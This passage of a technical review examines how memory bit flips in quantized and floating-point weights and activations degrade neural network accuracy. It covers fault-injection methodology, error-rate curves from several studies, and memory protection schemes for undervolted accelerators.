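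In fixed-point storage, a bit flip in the scale is rare but severe. The chip needs the scale, also called the step, to turn the stored integers back into weights, and often also needs a zero-point, the integer that stands for zero. All the weights in a layer usually share one scale and one zero-point, so a flip in the scale multiplies every weight in the layer by the same wrong factor.

*From Arithmetic to Logic* treats bit flips in the scale and zero-point shared by a layer's weights as unlikely because these two numbers take up so few bits. In a layer of 100,000 8-bit weights with a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit zero-point, only about one flip in 20,000 hits them. But at a bit error rate of 1%, there is a 33% chance that at least one of these 40 bits is wrong, so the scale and zero-point need reliable memory at such rates.

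### Floating-point numbers

Floating-point formats work like scientific notation in base 2. One bit gives the sign, a group of bits gives the exponent, which sets the scale, and the rest give the fraction, which holds the digits:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − bias) × 1.fraction

The bias is a constant that allows negative powers. FP16 has 5 exponent bits, 10 fraction bits and a bias of 15. BF16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits, FP32 has 8 and 23, and both use a bias of 127. Language models commonly use BF16 because it covers the same range as FP32 in half the space.

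The number 0.5 is 2 to the power of −1, so its stored exponent in FP16 is 14, or 01110 in binary. If the highest exponent bit flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the value becomes 2 to the power of 15, which is 32,768. If the lowest fraction bit flips, the value changes by only about 0.0005. The table gives the new value of 0.5 after different flips.

| Flipped bit | FP16 | BF16 | FP32 |
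|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 0.002 | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 | 0.504 | 0.50000006 |

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for protecting memory against large errors, derives the general rules. A flipped sign bit changes a number by twice its size. One flipped fraction bit changes it by at most half its size, and flipping all the fraction bits changes it by less than its size. If the lowest exponent bit is number 0, a 0-to-1 flip in exponent bit k multiplies the value by 2^(2^k), and a 1-to-0 flip divides it by the same factor. For the highest exponent bit, the factor is 65,536 in FP16 and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in BF16. According to *Not All Errors Are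 Equal*, language models are more vulnerable to flips in BF16 than in FP16 because BF16 has a larger exponent field.

The direction of a flip therefore matters far more in floating point than in fixed point. A 1-to-0 flip in the exponent moves the number towards zero, so the error is never larger than the number itself, while a 0-to-1 flip can produce an error of almost any size. The highest exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, which includes most weights, so a flip there is nearly always 0-to-1. That flip turns 1 into infinity and any number between 1 and 2 into NaN ("not a number"), and any further arithmetic on a NaN also gives NaN.

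A stored zero, whose bits are all 0, becomes 2 in all three formats if its highest exponent bit flips. Koppula and colleagues note that zeros are sensitive to memory errors. This is one of their reasons for not using pruning, which sets small weights to zero, to make networks more tolerant of errors.

The size of the error also depends on the original value. When the highest exponent bit flips in FP16, a weight of 0.001 becomes about 66, which is far less harmful than the 32,768 that a weight of 0.5 becomes. In BF16, the same flip turns 0.001 into about 3 × 10³⁵, so a small original value offers no protection.

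Earlier studies of scientific computing were more reassuring because they used 64-bit numbers, which have 52 fraction bits. *Exploiting Data Representation for Fault Tolerance* (2013) found that flipping any fraction bit causes an error no larger than the number's own order of magnitude. *Relative error due to a single bit-flip in floating-point arithmetic* (2013) calculated that more than half of all single flips change a 64-bit number by less than one part in a million. In short formats, no flip has so small an effect. Flipping even the lowest fraction bit of an FP16 number changes it by 0.05 to 0.1%, and 6 of its 16 bits are sign or exponent bits.

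### What a wrong weight does to a sum

Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 products of an input and a weight, and every input and weight is between −1 and 1. One weight is 0.5 and its input is 0.8, so it contributes 0.4 to the sum. If this weight is stored in FP16 and its highest exponent bit flips, the weight becomes 32,768 and contributes about 26,214. The other 999 products can change the sum by at most 999, so the sum lies between about 25,200 and 27,200 and depends almost entirely on one input.

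The error then spreads to the next layer. Many networks use the ReLU function, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it passes the huge value on in full. Each neuron in the next layer that reads this value multiplies it by its own weight, and the result outweighs that neuron's other inputs too. The largest number FP16 can hold is 65,504, so multiplying the value by 3 gives infinity. Functions with a maximum output, such as the sigmoid, which lies between 0 and 1, limit the value to that maximum. Koppula and colleagues describe the same effect in FP32, where one exponent error creates a value above 10⁸ that dominates ordinary weights of less than 10.

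In 8-bit fixed point with a q_max of 1, the worst single flip moves the same weight by about 1 and the sum by about 0.8. The neuron still responds to its other inputs. When many weights have errors, some raise the sum and others lower it, so they partly cancel, and the typical error grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. In two's complement, flips also pull each weight towards zero on average, by about 2% of its value at a BER of 1%, and this shift does not cancel.

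In both formats, a wrong weight usually has no effect when its input is zero. The exception is a floating-point weight that has become infinity or NaN, because multiplying either by zero gives NaN. ReLU produces many zeros, so the same faulty memory can corrupt the output for one image but not for the next.

The average error is a poor summary of bit flips in floating-point numbers because most flips barely change the number, while a few produce values so large that they almost entirely determine the average. *From Arithmetic to Logic* shows that the worst-case expected squared error grows doubly exponentially with the number of exponent bits, even though the calculation leaves out infinities and NaNs.

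The same study also models how errors accumulate over layers. It assumes that each layer multiplies the squared error it receives by a fixed factor g and adds new error ν of its own. After L layers, the squared error is

ν × (1 − g^L) / (1 − g)

for any g other than 1. If g is 0.5, the total levels off at 2ν no matter how deep the network is. If g is 2, it reaches 1,023ν after ten layers. Real layers do not all have the same factor, so the formula explains why depth can either dampen or amplify errors, but it does not give the error of a particular network.

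### Why smaller weights do not help by themselves

Flips do less damage when q_max is small, but dividing all the weights by 10 to shrink q_max does not make a network safer. The step Δ also shrinks by a factor of 10, so w/Δ stays the same and the memory holds exactly the same bits. The error from any flip is 10 times smaller, but so is the weight it hits, which leaves the relative error unchanged. With ReLU layers, the scores for all the classes shrink by the same factor, so the highest score remains the highest.

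Stutz and colleagues tested whether scaling down a network's weights protects it from bit errors, using a network whose predictions do not depend on the scale of its weights. At a bit error rate of 1%, its test error was 35.25%. After they scaled its weights down to the range of a second network, which had been trained with a cap on weight size, the error was 35.28%. The second network's error was 16.09%. The cap helped because it changed the weights relative to one another, so that the network's output depended on more of them.

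In fixed point, the relative error therefore depends on how large q_max is compared with a typical weight. Removing one outlier reduces this error because it narrows the range without shrinking the other weights. In floating point, scaling the weights doesn't help against the most dangerous flips either, because flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies any weight below 1 by the same factor.

### From a wrong number to a wrong answer

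This arithmetic gives the change in a number or a sum, but not its effect on the network's final answer. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so an error that raises all the scores equally doesn't change the answer, while a tiny error can change it when the top two classes are almost tied.

The variance of the errors is not enough to predict the damage either. Mubarik and colleagues added random bit flips or Gaussian noise of the same variance to the calculations of SD3.5-Medium, an image generator. The flips damaged the images by 28 to 40 decibels more, a squared error about 600 to 10,000 times as large. A few very large errors can have the same variance as many small ones and still affect the output very differently.

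Even an enormous error in a stored number may have no visible effect. Ko and colleagues randomly flipped the highest exponent bit of BF16 weights and activations in the language model Llama-3.2-1B. At a BER of 10⁻¹¹ in that bit, each trial had about 1.5 flips on average, so roughly 78 of the 100 trials should have contained at least one. Only 10 trials ended with accuracy close to random guessing. At a tenth of that rate, where most trials had no flips, one trial in 100 still collapsed. A single flip in this bit can therefore ruin a model but usually does not, and the only way to find out is to run the network with the error in place.

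## Simulated errors in the weights of image classifiers

Researchers usually inject faults into image classifiers, which have a simple score, the share of test images they label wrongly. Weights are the easiest data to corrupt because a program can change them once, before the test, and then run the network as usual. Simulation is also fast. Koppula and colleagues estimated accuracy 80 to 90 times faster in software than on their test board with real DRAM.

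### The standard procedure

The tests by Stutz and colleagues follow four steps:

1. Convert the trained weights to integers, for example of 8 bits.
2. Flip bits at random under the uniform model, at a chosen bit error rate (BER).
3. Convert the integers back to weights and run the network on the whole test set.
4. Repeat with new random numbers, then report the average error and its standard deviation.

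Stutz and colleagues drew 50 sets of random numbers in advance, one for each simulated chip, and used the same 50 for every network and every BER. Two networks of the same size therefore have the same faulty cells, so neither does better just because its errors happened to fall in harmless places.

The program classifies all 10,000 test images with the same corrupted weights, as a chip with permanent faults would. It does its arithmetic in floating point, so the test covers faulty memory but not the low-precision arithmetic of a real accelerator.

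A BER of 1% flips roughly 440,000 bits in the main classifier. About 55,000 of these are the highest bit of a weight, where flips do the most damage. A BER of 0.1% flips about 44,000 bits in total.

### How the error rises with the BER

The table shows average robust error for two 8-bit classifiers that were not trained to resist bit errors. Both use the best of the number formats that Stutz and colleagues compared. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes of photographs instead of ten. The number after ± is the standard deviation over the 50 patterns.

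| BER | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No bit errors | 4.32% | 18.53% |
| 0.01% (10⁻⁴) | 4.60 ± 0.08% | 19.95 ± 0.16% |
| 0.05% (5 × 10⁻⁴) | 5.10 ± 0.13% | 22.68 ± 0.63% |
| 0.1% | 5.54 ± 0.20% | 25.90 ± 1.01% |
| 0.5% | 11.28 ± 1.47% | 87.24 ± 3.99% |
| 1% | 32.05 ± 6.00% | 98.77 ± 0.31% |
| 1.5% | 68.65 ± 9.23% | Not reported |

On CIFAR-10, the classification error rises by little more than one percentage point up to a BER of 0.1% and then climbs steeply. At a BER of 2.5%, the error reaches 89%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. If the error may rise by at most one percentage point, the tolerable BER lies between 0.05% and 0.1%. Accepting a BER of 1% would save about 30% of the SRAM's energy per access, but that rate is far too high for this network without protection.

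The CIFAR-100 classifier passes the same margin at a BER between 0.005% and 0.01%, about ten times lower. A classifier for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is much more tolerant. Its error rises only from 0.40% to 0.69% at a BER of 1%, although it reaches 86% at 5%. Stutz and colleagues attribute the lower tolerance on CIFAR-100 to the harder task. But the three networks also differ in size, from 1.1 million weights for MNIST to about 20 million for CIFAR-100, and the CIFAR-100 network has a different design, so the task may not be the only cause.

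Accuracy varies most between error patterns where the curve is steepest. At a BER of 1.5%, its standard deviation on CIFAR-10 is 9 percentage points, so two chips with the same BER can give very different accuracy. The spread is small at very low rates, where almost every pattern is harmless, and at very high rates, where every pattern ruins the network.

These curves also depend on how the network normalizes its activations, that is, rescales them to a standard range between layers. Many image classifiers use batch normalization, which relies on averages collected during training. Stutz and colleagues used group normalization, which calculates the averages separately for each image. On CIFAR-10, batch normalization gave a slightly lower clean error, 3.83%, but at a BER of 0.5% its robust error was 52.52%, compared with 11.28% for group normalization.

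They suspect that batch normalization's stored averages no longer fit the activations once the weights contain errors. When they recalculated the averages from the test images, the classification error fell to 9.63%. A standard classifier with batch normalization may therefore fail at lower bit error rates than the table suggests.

### The number format can matter more than the network

The CIFAR-10 classifier did equally well in several 8-bit formats without bit errors, but with them its performance varied greatly between formats. In the comparison by Stutz and colleagues, each row after the first changes one thing about the format in the row above.

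| Format | Clean error | Robust error at 0.05% (5 × 10⁻⁴) | Robust error at 0.5% | Robust error at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One symmetric range for the whole network | 4.63% | 86.01% | 90.71% | 90.57% |
| One symmetric range per layer | 4.36% | 5.51% | 24.76% | 72.65% |
| Asymmetric range per layer | 4.36% | 6.47% | 40.78% | 76.72% |
| Unsigned instead of signed integers | 4.42% | 6.97% | 17.00% | 54.57% |
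| Rounding to the nearest integer | 4.32% | 5.10% | 11.28% | 32.05% |

The formats' clean errors differ by only 0.31 percentage points, but their robust errors at a BER of 0.5% range from 11% to 91%. Comparing them only on error-free memory would therefore give a designer little reason to choose one over another.

The largest improvement comes from giving each layer its own range, so that the layer with the largest weights no longer sets the quantization step for all the others. Even at a BER of 0.01%, a single range for the whole network more than doubled the error, to 10.70%.

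The other changes do not help at every rate. At a BER of 0.05%, the symmetric format with one range per layer does better than both asymmetric formats without rounding. Unsigned integers do better only at higher rates, so a comparison at a single rate can be misleading.

The networks in this table used their number format during training. Stutz and colleagues also converted a network to the best format after ordinary training, and its error at a BER of 1% was 30.58%, almost the same as for the network trained with that format. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the format rather than from the network adapting to it.

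The 4-bit network did worse than the 8-bit network, with an error of 50.45% at a BER of 1%, even though it stores half as many bits. The same BER therefore causes half as many flips, but every flip in a 4-bit weight moves it by at least a fifteenth of its range, which is one reason for the higher error.

Rounding mattered even more for 4-bit weights. In networks trained with a cap on weight size, the error at a BER of 0.01% was 5.49% with rounding and 90.46% without it. Without rounding, the error stayed near 90% at every rate up to 1.5%. The lowest rate flips only about 2,200 of that network's bits, so the flips alone may not explain an error this high.

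### Ares: tolerance across different networks

An earlier study, *Ares* (Reagen, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), compared very different networks under the same procedure. Its software injects uniformly random bit flips into a network running on a graphics processor. Older tools alter a program while it runs and could slow it down by a factor of up to 488, too much for testing many error patterns at many rates. Ares changes the weights before the test and adds no delay.

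Reagen and colleagues tested five image classifiers and a network that recognizes spoken digits. The classifiers ranged from a network with 270,000 weights for MNIST to VGG16, which has about 135 million weights and sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The researchers stored all weights in Q3.13, a 16-bit fixed-point format that has 3 bits before the binary point and 13 after it and covers numbers from about −4 to 4.

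In every network, accuracy stayed almost the same up to a threshold bit error rate and then fell quickly. The highest rate without any loss of accuracy ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁹ for VGG16 to 6 × 10⁻⁶ for a small convolutional network on MNIST, a factor of 1,500. The steep drops began at rates orders of magnitude higher than these.

Part of this factor comes from network size. VGG16 has about 2.2 billion stored bits in this format, so its limit corresponds to about 9 flips. The small network has about 9.6 million, so its limit corresponds to about 58 flips. The two limits differ by a factor of about 6 in number of flips, compared with 1,500 in error rate.

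The number format of the weights also affects how many errors a network tolerates. Reagen and colleagues found that a small fully connected network for MNIST tolerated a BER ten times higher with 8-bit weights that had only 2 bits before the binary point than with Q3.13 weights. The narrower range halves the change in a weight when its highest bit flips. For each network, they also chose the smallest format that preserved its error-free accuracy. For ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier, this was Q3.13. The other five networks all tolerated more errors in their smallest format than in Q3.13.

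Tolerance also differed between the layers of a single network. In a classifier for CIFAR-10, one layer tolerated a BER 2,781 times higher than another before accuracy fell. Koppula and colleagues later found a much smaller difference, with the first and last convolutional layers tolerating rates 2 to 3 times lower than the average middle layer. However, they measured this in networks they had retrained with errors.

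To check the simulation, Reagen and colleagues compared it with a real accelerator chip running a three-layer network on MNIST. They lowered the voltage of the SRAM that held the weights, read the BER from counters on the chip, and simulated random flips at the same rate. The simulated and measured classification errors differed by 12% on average, which is good agreement, but the comparison covered only one small network on one chip.

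The 2018 Ares limits for large networks look too pessimistic as a general guide. Reagen and colleagues always used one range for all the layers of a network, and a later comparison by Stutz and colleagues shows that this choice alone can raise the error from 5.5% to 86% at a BER of 0.05%. The limits also allow no loss of accuracy, whereas most designers accept a small one. The finding that networks and layers vary widely is still useful, as is the advice to measure each network separately.

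### Searching for the tolerable BER

Testing a network at every possible BER would take too long, so Koppula and colleagues use a binary search. The search starts with a low rate that the network tolerates and a high one that it does not. Each step tests a rate between the two. If accuracy stays within the margin, that rate becomes the new lower limit; otherwise it becomes the new upper limit.

The search works on a logarithmic scale, which means that the next rate to test is the geometric mean of the two limits:

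next BER = √(lower limit × upper limit)

With limits of 0.0001% (10⁻⁶) and 10%, the first test is at about 0.03% (3 × 10⁻⁴). If the network passes, the next test is at about 0.56%. After seven tests, the two limits differ by only about 9%. The logarithmic scale helps because the tolerable BERs of different networks can differ by several powers of ten.

A binary search works only if accuracy always falls as the BER rises. Koppula and colleagues found this in their networks, and Stutz and colleagues found that the average error rose steadily in theirs. But some networks trained on one fixed pattern of errors do worse at a lower BER than at the one used in training. The search result is also uncertain near the limit, where a network can pass with one set of error patterns and fail with another.

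Koppula and colleagues list the tolerable rates, from 0.5% to 5%, that this search found in eight networks. These networks had been retrained with bit errors, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary classifiers.

### Do larger networks tolerate more errors?

Koppula and colleagues also tested their networks before any retraining and report that larger networks tolerate higher BERs before losing accuracy. VGG-16, which Reagen and colleagues call VGG16, kept its accuracy until the BER passed 1%, while SqueezeNet1.1, a very compact classifier, lost accuracy at a BER below 0.1%. The paper does not show the curves behind this comparison. Koppula and colleagues attribute the general tolerance of networks to large networks having more weights than they need, so that losing some matters little.

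Other results do not fit a simple rule. In the Ares tests, VGG16 had the lowest limit. Stutz and colleagues compared two networks of the same family on CIFAR-10. At a BER of 0.5%, the error was 13.89% for ResNet-20 and 32.94% for the larger ResNet-50, which has 23.5 million weights.

On this evidence, a network's size is a poor guide to its tolerance of bit errors, though none of these comparisons isolates the effect of size. Even without bit errors, ResNet-50 had an error of 6.81% with group normalization, against 3.67% with batch normalization. SqueezeNet1.1 was designed to have few spare weights. The two results for VGG16 differ by a factor of millions because the studies used different formats and different definitions of failure, and because Koppula and colleagues also removed impossibly large values.

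Size does affect how well networks in 32-bit floating point (FP32) tolerate bit errors. Koppula and colleagues found that the accuracy of large networks collapsed at BERs above 0.0001% (10⁻⁶). Their version of ResNet101 takes up 163 MB, so this rate flips about 1,300 of its bits, including about 40 in the highest exponent bit, the most damaging position. Across eight FP32 networks, the tolerable BER was only 0.00001% (10⁻⁷) until they replaced impossible values with zero. These tests are from 2019, but newer FP32 networks face the same risk because it comes from the number format.

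### Errors that line up

In the uniform model, every bit fails independently of its neighbours. Koppula and colleagues compared this model with three other error patterns in ResNet101, using error models fitted to a DRAM module with a shortened activation wait. They injected errors into both weights and feature maps, so their results do not show the effect of weight errors alone.

Errors concentrated in certain columns did the most harm, especially in FP32. In this setup, the highest bits of different numbers shared a column, so a column with many weak cells corrupted the most important bit of many numbers.

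Errors concentrated in rows did the most harm to 4-bit networks. A 2 KB row holds 4,096 numbers of 4 bits but only 512 numbers of 32 bits, so one bad row corrupts many more neighbouring values. Koppula and colleagues found that clusters of wrong values hurt accuracy more than scattered ones because the errors interact as they pass through the network.

Stutz and colleagues tested the assumption with maps of real errors from three SRAM chips. They placed the weights of the CIFAR-10 classifier on each map in order and flipped the bits that the map marked as faulty. They repeated this from several starting positions on the map and averaged the results. The classifier had not been trained to resist errors.

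| Source of the errors | BER | Robust error | Uniform errors at a similar rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 1, errors scattered | 0.86% | 23.57% | 32.05% at 1% |
| Chip 2, errors along columns | About 1% | 74.00% | 32.05% at 1% |
| Chip 3, errors along columns | About 0.5% | 80.49% | 11.28% at 0.5% |

The uniform model gives a reasonable prediction for the first chip but is far too optimistic for the other two. The rows in the maps are 128 bits wide and hold exactly sixteen 8-bit weights, so a bad column affects the same bit position in row after row. Most flips on the second and third chips also went from 0 to 1, which always raises a weight in the unsigned format. These flips cannot cancel one another, which may add to the damage.

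The pattern of bit errors mattered much less at low rates. The classification error was 6.00% with the second chip at a BER of 0.14% and 5.47% with the third at about 0.03%, both close to the results under the uniform model. The assumption of independent bit errors is therefore safest when the BER is low.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies inject errors into newer networks, but their methods differ too much for their error rates to be compared easily. *SANAI* (2026), which proposes hiding error-correcting information inside the weights, defines BER as Stutz and colleagues do. Without that protection, its 8-bit ResNet-18 classifier was no better than guessing by the time the BER reached 8%. This agrees with the older curves, in which the CIFAR-10 network was close to guessing at 2.5%.

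Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, have also replaced convolutional networks in many tests. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) reports, for each bit position, the highest bit error rate that causes no loss of accuracy in three families of vision transformers. It judges loss using a 95% confidence interval, so a tiny drop that could be due to chance doesn't count. Errors in the lowest bits had very little effect on accuracy, as expected, since those bits change a weight's value the least.

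Some studies use a per-word fault rate instead of the BER. In *RAPID-DNN* (2026), a method for dividing a network between several processors, each affected word gets exactly one flipped bit, so for 8-bit words a fault rate of 1% is a BER of 0.125%. If one network seems to tolerate eight times as many errors as another, the reason may be that its error rate was measured per word.

The choice of which bits to flip also affects the result. *AFarePart* (2025), another method for dividing networks, flips only the lowest bits of quantized weights in its tests, on the grounds that these faults are especially common in low-power devices. Chip measurements give little support for this in undervolted memory, where a weak cell can hold any bit of a number. A flip in the lowest bit changes a weight by only one step, so these tests will make a network look more tolerant than it would be on a chip with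 random errors.

In *SPINE*, Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier work for ignoring how weights are actually arranged in memory. They use a debugger to flip weight bits in the compiled program running on a small processor, and let the flips accumulate. They aim to simulate radiation, which adds errors over time, whereas lowering the voltage makes many cells fail at once. Still, their method could also show how the layout of weights changes the effect of low-voltage errors.

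Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022) measure a network's accuracy given that an error has occurred, whereas researchers who study rare faults often report how frequently a device fails. Accuracy given an error is more relevant to undervolted memory, where errors are always present.

### How many error patterns are enough?

Fifty bit-error patterns are enough for a good estimate of the average classification error. Stutz and colleagues repeated one test of a CIFAR-10 classifier with a million patterns at a BER of 1%. The average error was 31.97%, compared with 32.05% for 50 patterns, and the standard deviation rose only from 6.00 to 6.35 percentage points.

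A low average error can hide rare failures. If 49 bit-error patterns give an error of 5% and one gives 90%, the average is only 6.7%. Reagen and colleagues found a similar skew in their small convolutional network. Over 100 patterns at a BER of 0.1%, the average error was 12.2% but the median was 6.8%. With the worst patterns, the network got some classes almost entirely wrong, and the damage was greatest when about half of the classes failed.

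The number of patterns matters much more for finding the worst cases. In a test of a small language model, *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports that 26 of 500 patterns (5.2%) caused a catastrophic failure, while most of the others left the model close to normal. At that rate, a study with 50 patterns would have a 7% chance of seeing no such failure, and if only 1% of patterns were catastrophic, the chance would be about 60%. The average of 50 patterns is therefore not enough for a manufacturer that needs to know how many of its chips will fail. Stutz and colleagues report the average and standard deviation over their million patterns, but not the worst result.

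The number of test images also limits how small a loss of accuracy can be detected. Mubarik and colleagues, who inject faults mainly into a network's calculated values rather than its weights, test their classifiers on 5,000 ImageNet images and allow accuracy to fall by one percentage point. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval with 5,000 images is about 1.1 points on either side, which is more than the allowed loss. They therefore also use a paired test, which compares the classifier's answers to the same images with and without the fault.

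Stutz and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee that takes both numbers into account. With n test images and l error patterns, the true average robust error exceeds the measured one by less than

√( ln((n + 1) / δ) / n ) × (√l + √n) / √l

except with probability δ. For 10,000 images, a million patterns and a δ of 1%, the limit is 4.1 percentage points. With 100,000 images it would be 1.7 points. With the usual 50 patterns and 10,000 images, however, the formula gives 56 points, which is no use in practice. The close match between 50 and a million patterns is better evidence for the smaller number than the guarantee is.

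The guarantee covers the average error over all chips and all images of the same kind, so it does not limit the error of a particular chip. Errors within a pattern need not be independent, so the guarantee would hold even for errors that line up along columns. But the simulated patterns must come from the same distribution as the faults in the real chips, and those from the uniform model did not for the second and third SRAM chips.

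## Simulated errors in the activations of image classifiers

Activations are harder to test than weights because they do not exist until the network processes an image. To put errors in activations, a program has to change some of the values each layer produces before passing them on, and repeat this for every image. Weights are the same for every input, so *TreeFI* (2026), a method for estimating a network's vulnerability from fewer injected faults, uses no images in its preliminary analysis of weights.

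### How activation faults differ from weight faults

A faulty cell in an activation memory damages whatever value the chip stores there, so its effect changes from layer to layer and from image to image, whereas a faulty cell in a weight memory damages one particular weight.

The most detailed studies of such faults come from the University of Zaragoza. In *Flip-and-Patch* (2024), Toca-Díaz, Hernández Palacios and colleagues simulated an accelerator with a 2 MB weight memory and two 2 MB activation memories. One activation memory supplies a layer's inputs while the other receives its outputs, and they swap roles for the next layer. The accelerator stores each layer's activations from the first address onwards, so cells near the start hold values from every second layer, while only the largest layers reach the cells near the end. In a network with 50 layers, one bad cell near the start can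 affect 25 values per image.

Most activations are also zero or small compared with the largest ones. *Shift-and-Safe* (Toca-Díaz, Gran Tejero and Valero, 2024), a follow-up study, examined the 16-bit activations of six image classifiers. Excluding the sign bit, the highest bit was 0 in 99.996% of activations, and the three highest bits were all 0 in 98.97%. Only a few unusually large values need these bits, but the network loses accuracy without them.

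The effect of a flip on an activation depends heavily on its direction. High-order bits are almost always 0, so a high-order cell stuck at 1 almost always changes the activation, while one stuck at 0 almost never does. In an 8-bit example from the Flip-and-Patch study, a single cell stuck at 1 turns −2.125 into −10.125. A memory that mostly flips 0 to 1, like two of the three SRAM chips that Stutz and colleagues profiled, is therefore more dangerous for activations than one that mostly flips 1 to 0.

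Activations also usually need a wider range than weights. In the ten networks of the Flip-and-Patch study, activations needed 3 to 8 bits before the binary point, while weights needed 0 to 4. A fault in the highest of these bits changes a value by 4 if there are 3 of them and by 128 if there are 8.

### The first Zaragoza study: accuracy without protection

Toca-Díaz and colleagues simulated their accelerator, using a fault map that other researchers had measured on an FPGA board. The board had no faults at 0.6 volts and stopped working below 0.54 volts. Its 4 MB of on-chip memory matched the combined size of the accelerator's two activation memories. After each layer, the simulation changed the activations according to the map, treating every faulty cell as permanently stuck at one value. The processing units and the weight memory stayed at a safe voltage.

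The ten networks, including AlexNet, DenseNet, MobileNet and VGG16, sorted 750 microscope images of colorectal tissue into eight classes. Their original accuracy ranged from 79% to 94%. The researchers report the share of this accuracy that remained, so 100% means no loss and random guessing scores about 13 to 16%.

The share of activations with at least one faulty cell was 0.005% at 0.58 volts, 0.107% at 0.56 volts and 0.904% at 0.54 volts. At 0.54 volts, at least 0.057% of all cells must therefore have been faulty, which is close to the highest rate that other researchers have measured on FPGA boards.

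Even this low rate severely reduced the accuracy of most of the networks. At 0.54 volts they kept only 32.5% of their original accuracy on average. In tests by Stutz and colleagues, errors in 0.05% of weight bits lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The number format may explain part of this gap. The simulated accelerator used one fixed-point format for all of a network's activations. Weights are much more vulnerable when the whole network shares one range than when each layer has its own, so a separate format for each layer might have made these activations more robust too.

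The damage depended mostly on the position of the faulty cells. To measure this, the researchers sorted the faulty 16-bit words into three groups and tested each group alone at 0.54 volts.

| Location of faults | Share of all activations | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low byte only | 0.45% | No loss, except a small one in Inception |
| High byte only | 0.45% | 32.7% of the original accuracy left on average, from 13.4% in SqueezeNet to 72.2% in DenseNet |
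| Both bytes | 0.004% | 47.1% left in SqueezeNet, 50.7% in Xception and 63.2% in VGG16 |

The last group makes up only 0.004% of the roughly one million 16-bit words in each activation memory, or about 42 words, yet it halved the accuracy of two networks.

Faults in the low byte did little harm partly because the networks needed only 9 to 15 bits per activation, including the sign, and the accelerator filled the rest of the 16-bit format with extra fraction bits. An 8-bit format has no spare bits, so a larger share of random flips would hit bits that matter. Inception, the one network that lost some accuracy, needs 8 bits before the binary point, so part of its low byte is more significant than in most of the other networks. It is also the deepest of the ten, so errors have more layers in which to grow.

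The effect of the same faulty memory varied greatly from image to image. The researchers compared the probabilities that each network assigned to the eight classes with and without faults. In most networks, the faults did not change the probabilities at all for some images, but for others they made the network switch to another class with full confidence.

### Flip-and-Patch

At 0.54 volts, a standard error-correcting code applied separately to every 16-bit word restored DenseNet and ResNet to their original accuracy, but the average accuracy over the ten networks was still only slightly more than half. A code that covered 8 bytes at a time, which needs fewer check bits, barely helped.

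Toca-Díaz and colleagues propose an alternative, Flip-and-Patch, which has two parts. If all the faulty cells of a word are in its high byte, the chip stores the activation with its bits in reverse order, so that the faulty cells hold the least important bits, and restores the order when it reads the word. In the earlier example, the stuck cell then changes −2.125 to −2.375 instead of −10.125.

Reversing the bits does not help a word with faults in both bytes. For these words, the chip keeps a correct copy in a separate 2.5 KB memory that stays at 0.6 volts. Two control bits per word record which treatment the word needs. The manufacturer sets these bits once, after testing the memory, and they do not depend on the network.

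Flipping alone restored every network to at least 77.2% of its original accuracy. Adding patching brought all ten close to 100%. On CIFAR-10, the same ten designs kept 28.5% of their accuracy without protection and 99.6% with it. The unprotected DenseNet did much worse on CIFAR-10 than on the tissue images, probably because its activations needed 9 bits before the binary point instead of 3, so a fault in the highest bit was 64 times as large.

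The protected memory used 10.5% less energy at 0.54 volts than an ordinary one at 0.6 volts, and 46.6% less than an ordinary one at the rated 0.9 volts. Most of the 46.6% saving is therefore available without protection, because lowering an ordinary memory from 0.9 to 0.6 volts, where no errors occur, would save roughly 40%. The control bits and extra circuits also make the protected memory 15.4% larger.

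The researchers compared Flip-and-Patch with a method that gives each layer its own voltage, the lowest at which the network keeps its accuracy. They adapted this method from ThUnderVolt, which was designed for errors in arithmetic circuits. Most layers of DenseNet and ResNet worked at 0.54 volts without protection, but other networks needed higher voltages in many layers. On average, Flip-and-Patch used 3.2% less energy than the per-layer method, even though the comparison ignored the overhead of switching voltages between layers.

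### Below 0.54 volts: Shift-and-Safe

The second Zaragoza study covers voltages at which the FPGA board no longer works. Toca-Díaz and colleagues therefore extrapolated fault maps for 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51 volts from the measured maps, using MoRS, the fault model by Yüksel and colleagues, and averaged their results over ten maps per voltage. No measurement on this board can confirm these maps. Yüksel and colleagues tested MoRS by injecting faults into weights, so its match with real activation errors is less certain.

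The table shows how many activations were faulty in these maps and why Flip-and-Patch failed. Each loss is a share of the original accuracy, averaged over six networks and measured with the other type of fault removed.

| Voltage | Faulty activations | Faults in both bytes | Loss from faults in both bytes | Loss from all other faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 V | 1.11% | 0.02% | None | None |
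| 0.53 V | 6.87% | 0.24% | 34% | 1% |
| 0.52 V | 23.79% | 0.78% | 61% | 27% |
| 0.51 V | 55.9% | 7.35% | 85% | 35% |

The small patching memory was the first part to fail. At 0.51 volts, the words with faults in both bytes took up 151 KB, about 60 times the patching memory's capacity. At the lowest voltages, there were also so many other faults that reversing the bits was no longer enough.

Shift-and-Safe reduces the errors that faulty memory cells cause in activations. The two highest bits after the sign are nearly always 0, so the chip can drop them and move the remaining bits two places up before storing an activation in a faulty word. Each faulty cell then holds a bit worth a quarter as much. In one 8-bit example, a fault that would have changed −3.75 to −2.75 changes it to −3.5. If the faults are in the high byte, the chip also reverses the order of the bits. Average accuracy was 0.6%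 lower with a shift of one place than with a shift of two, and 2.7% lower with a shift of three, which drops too many bits that are not 0.
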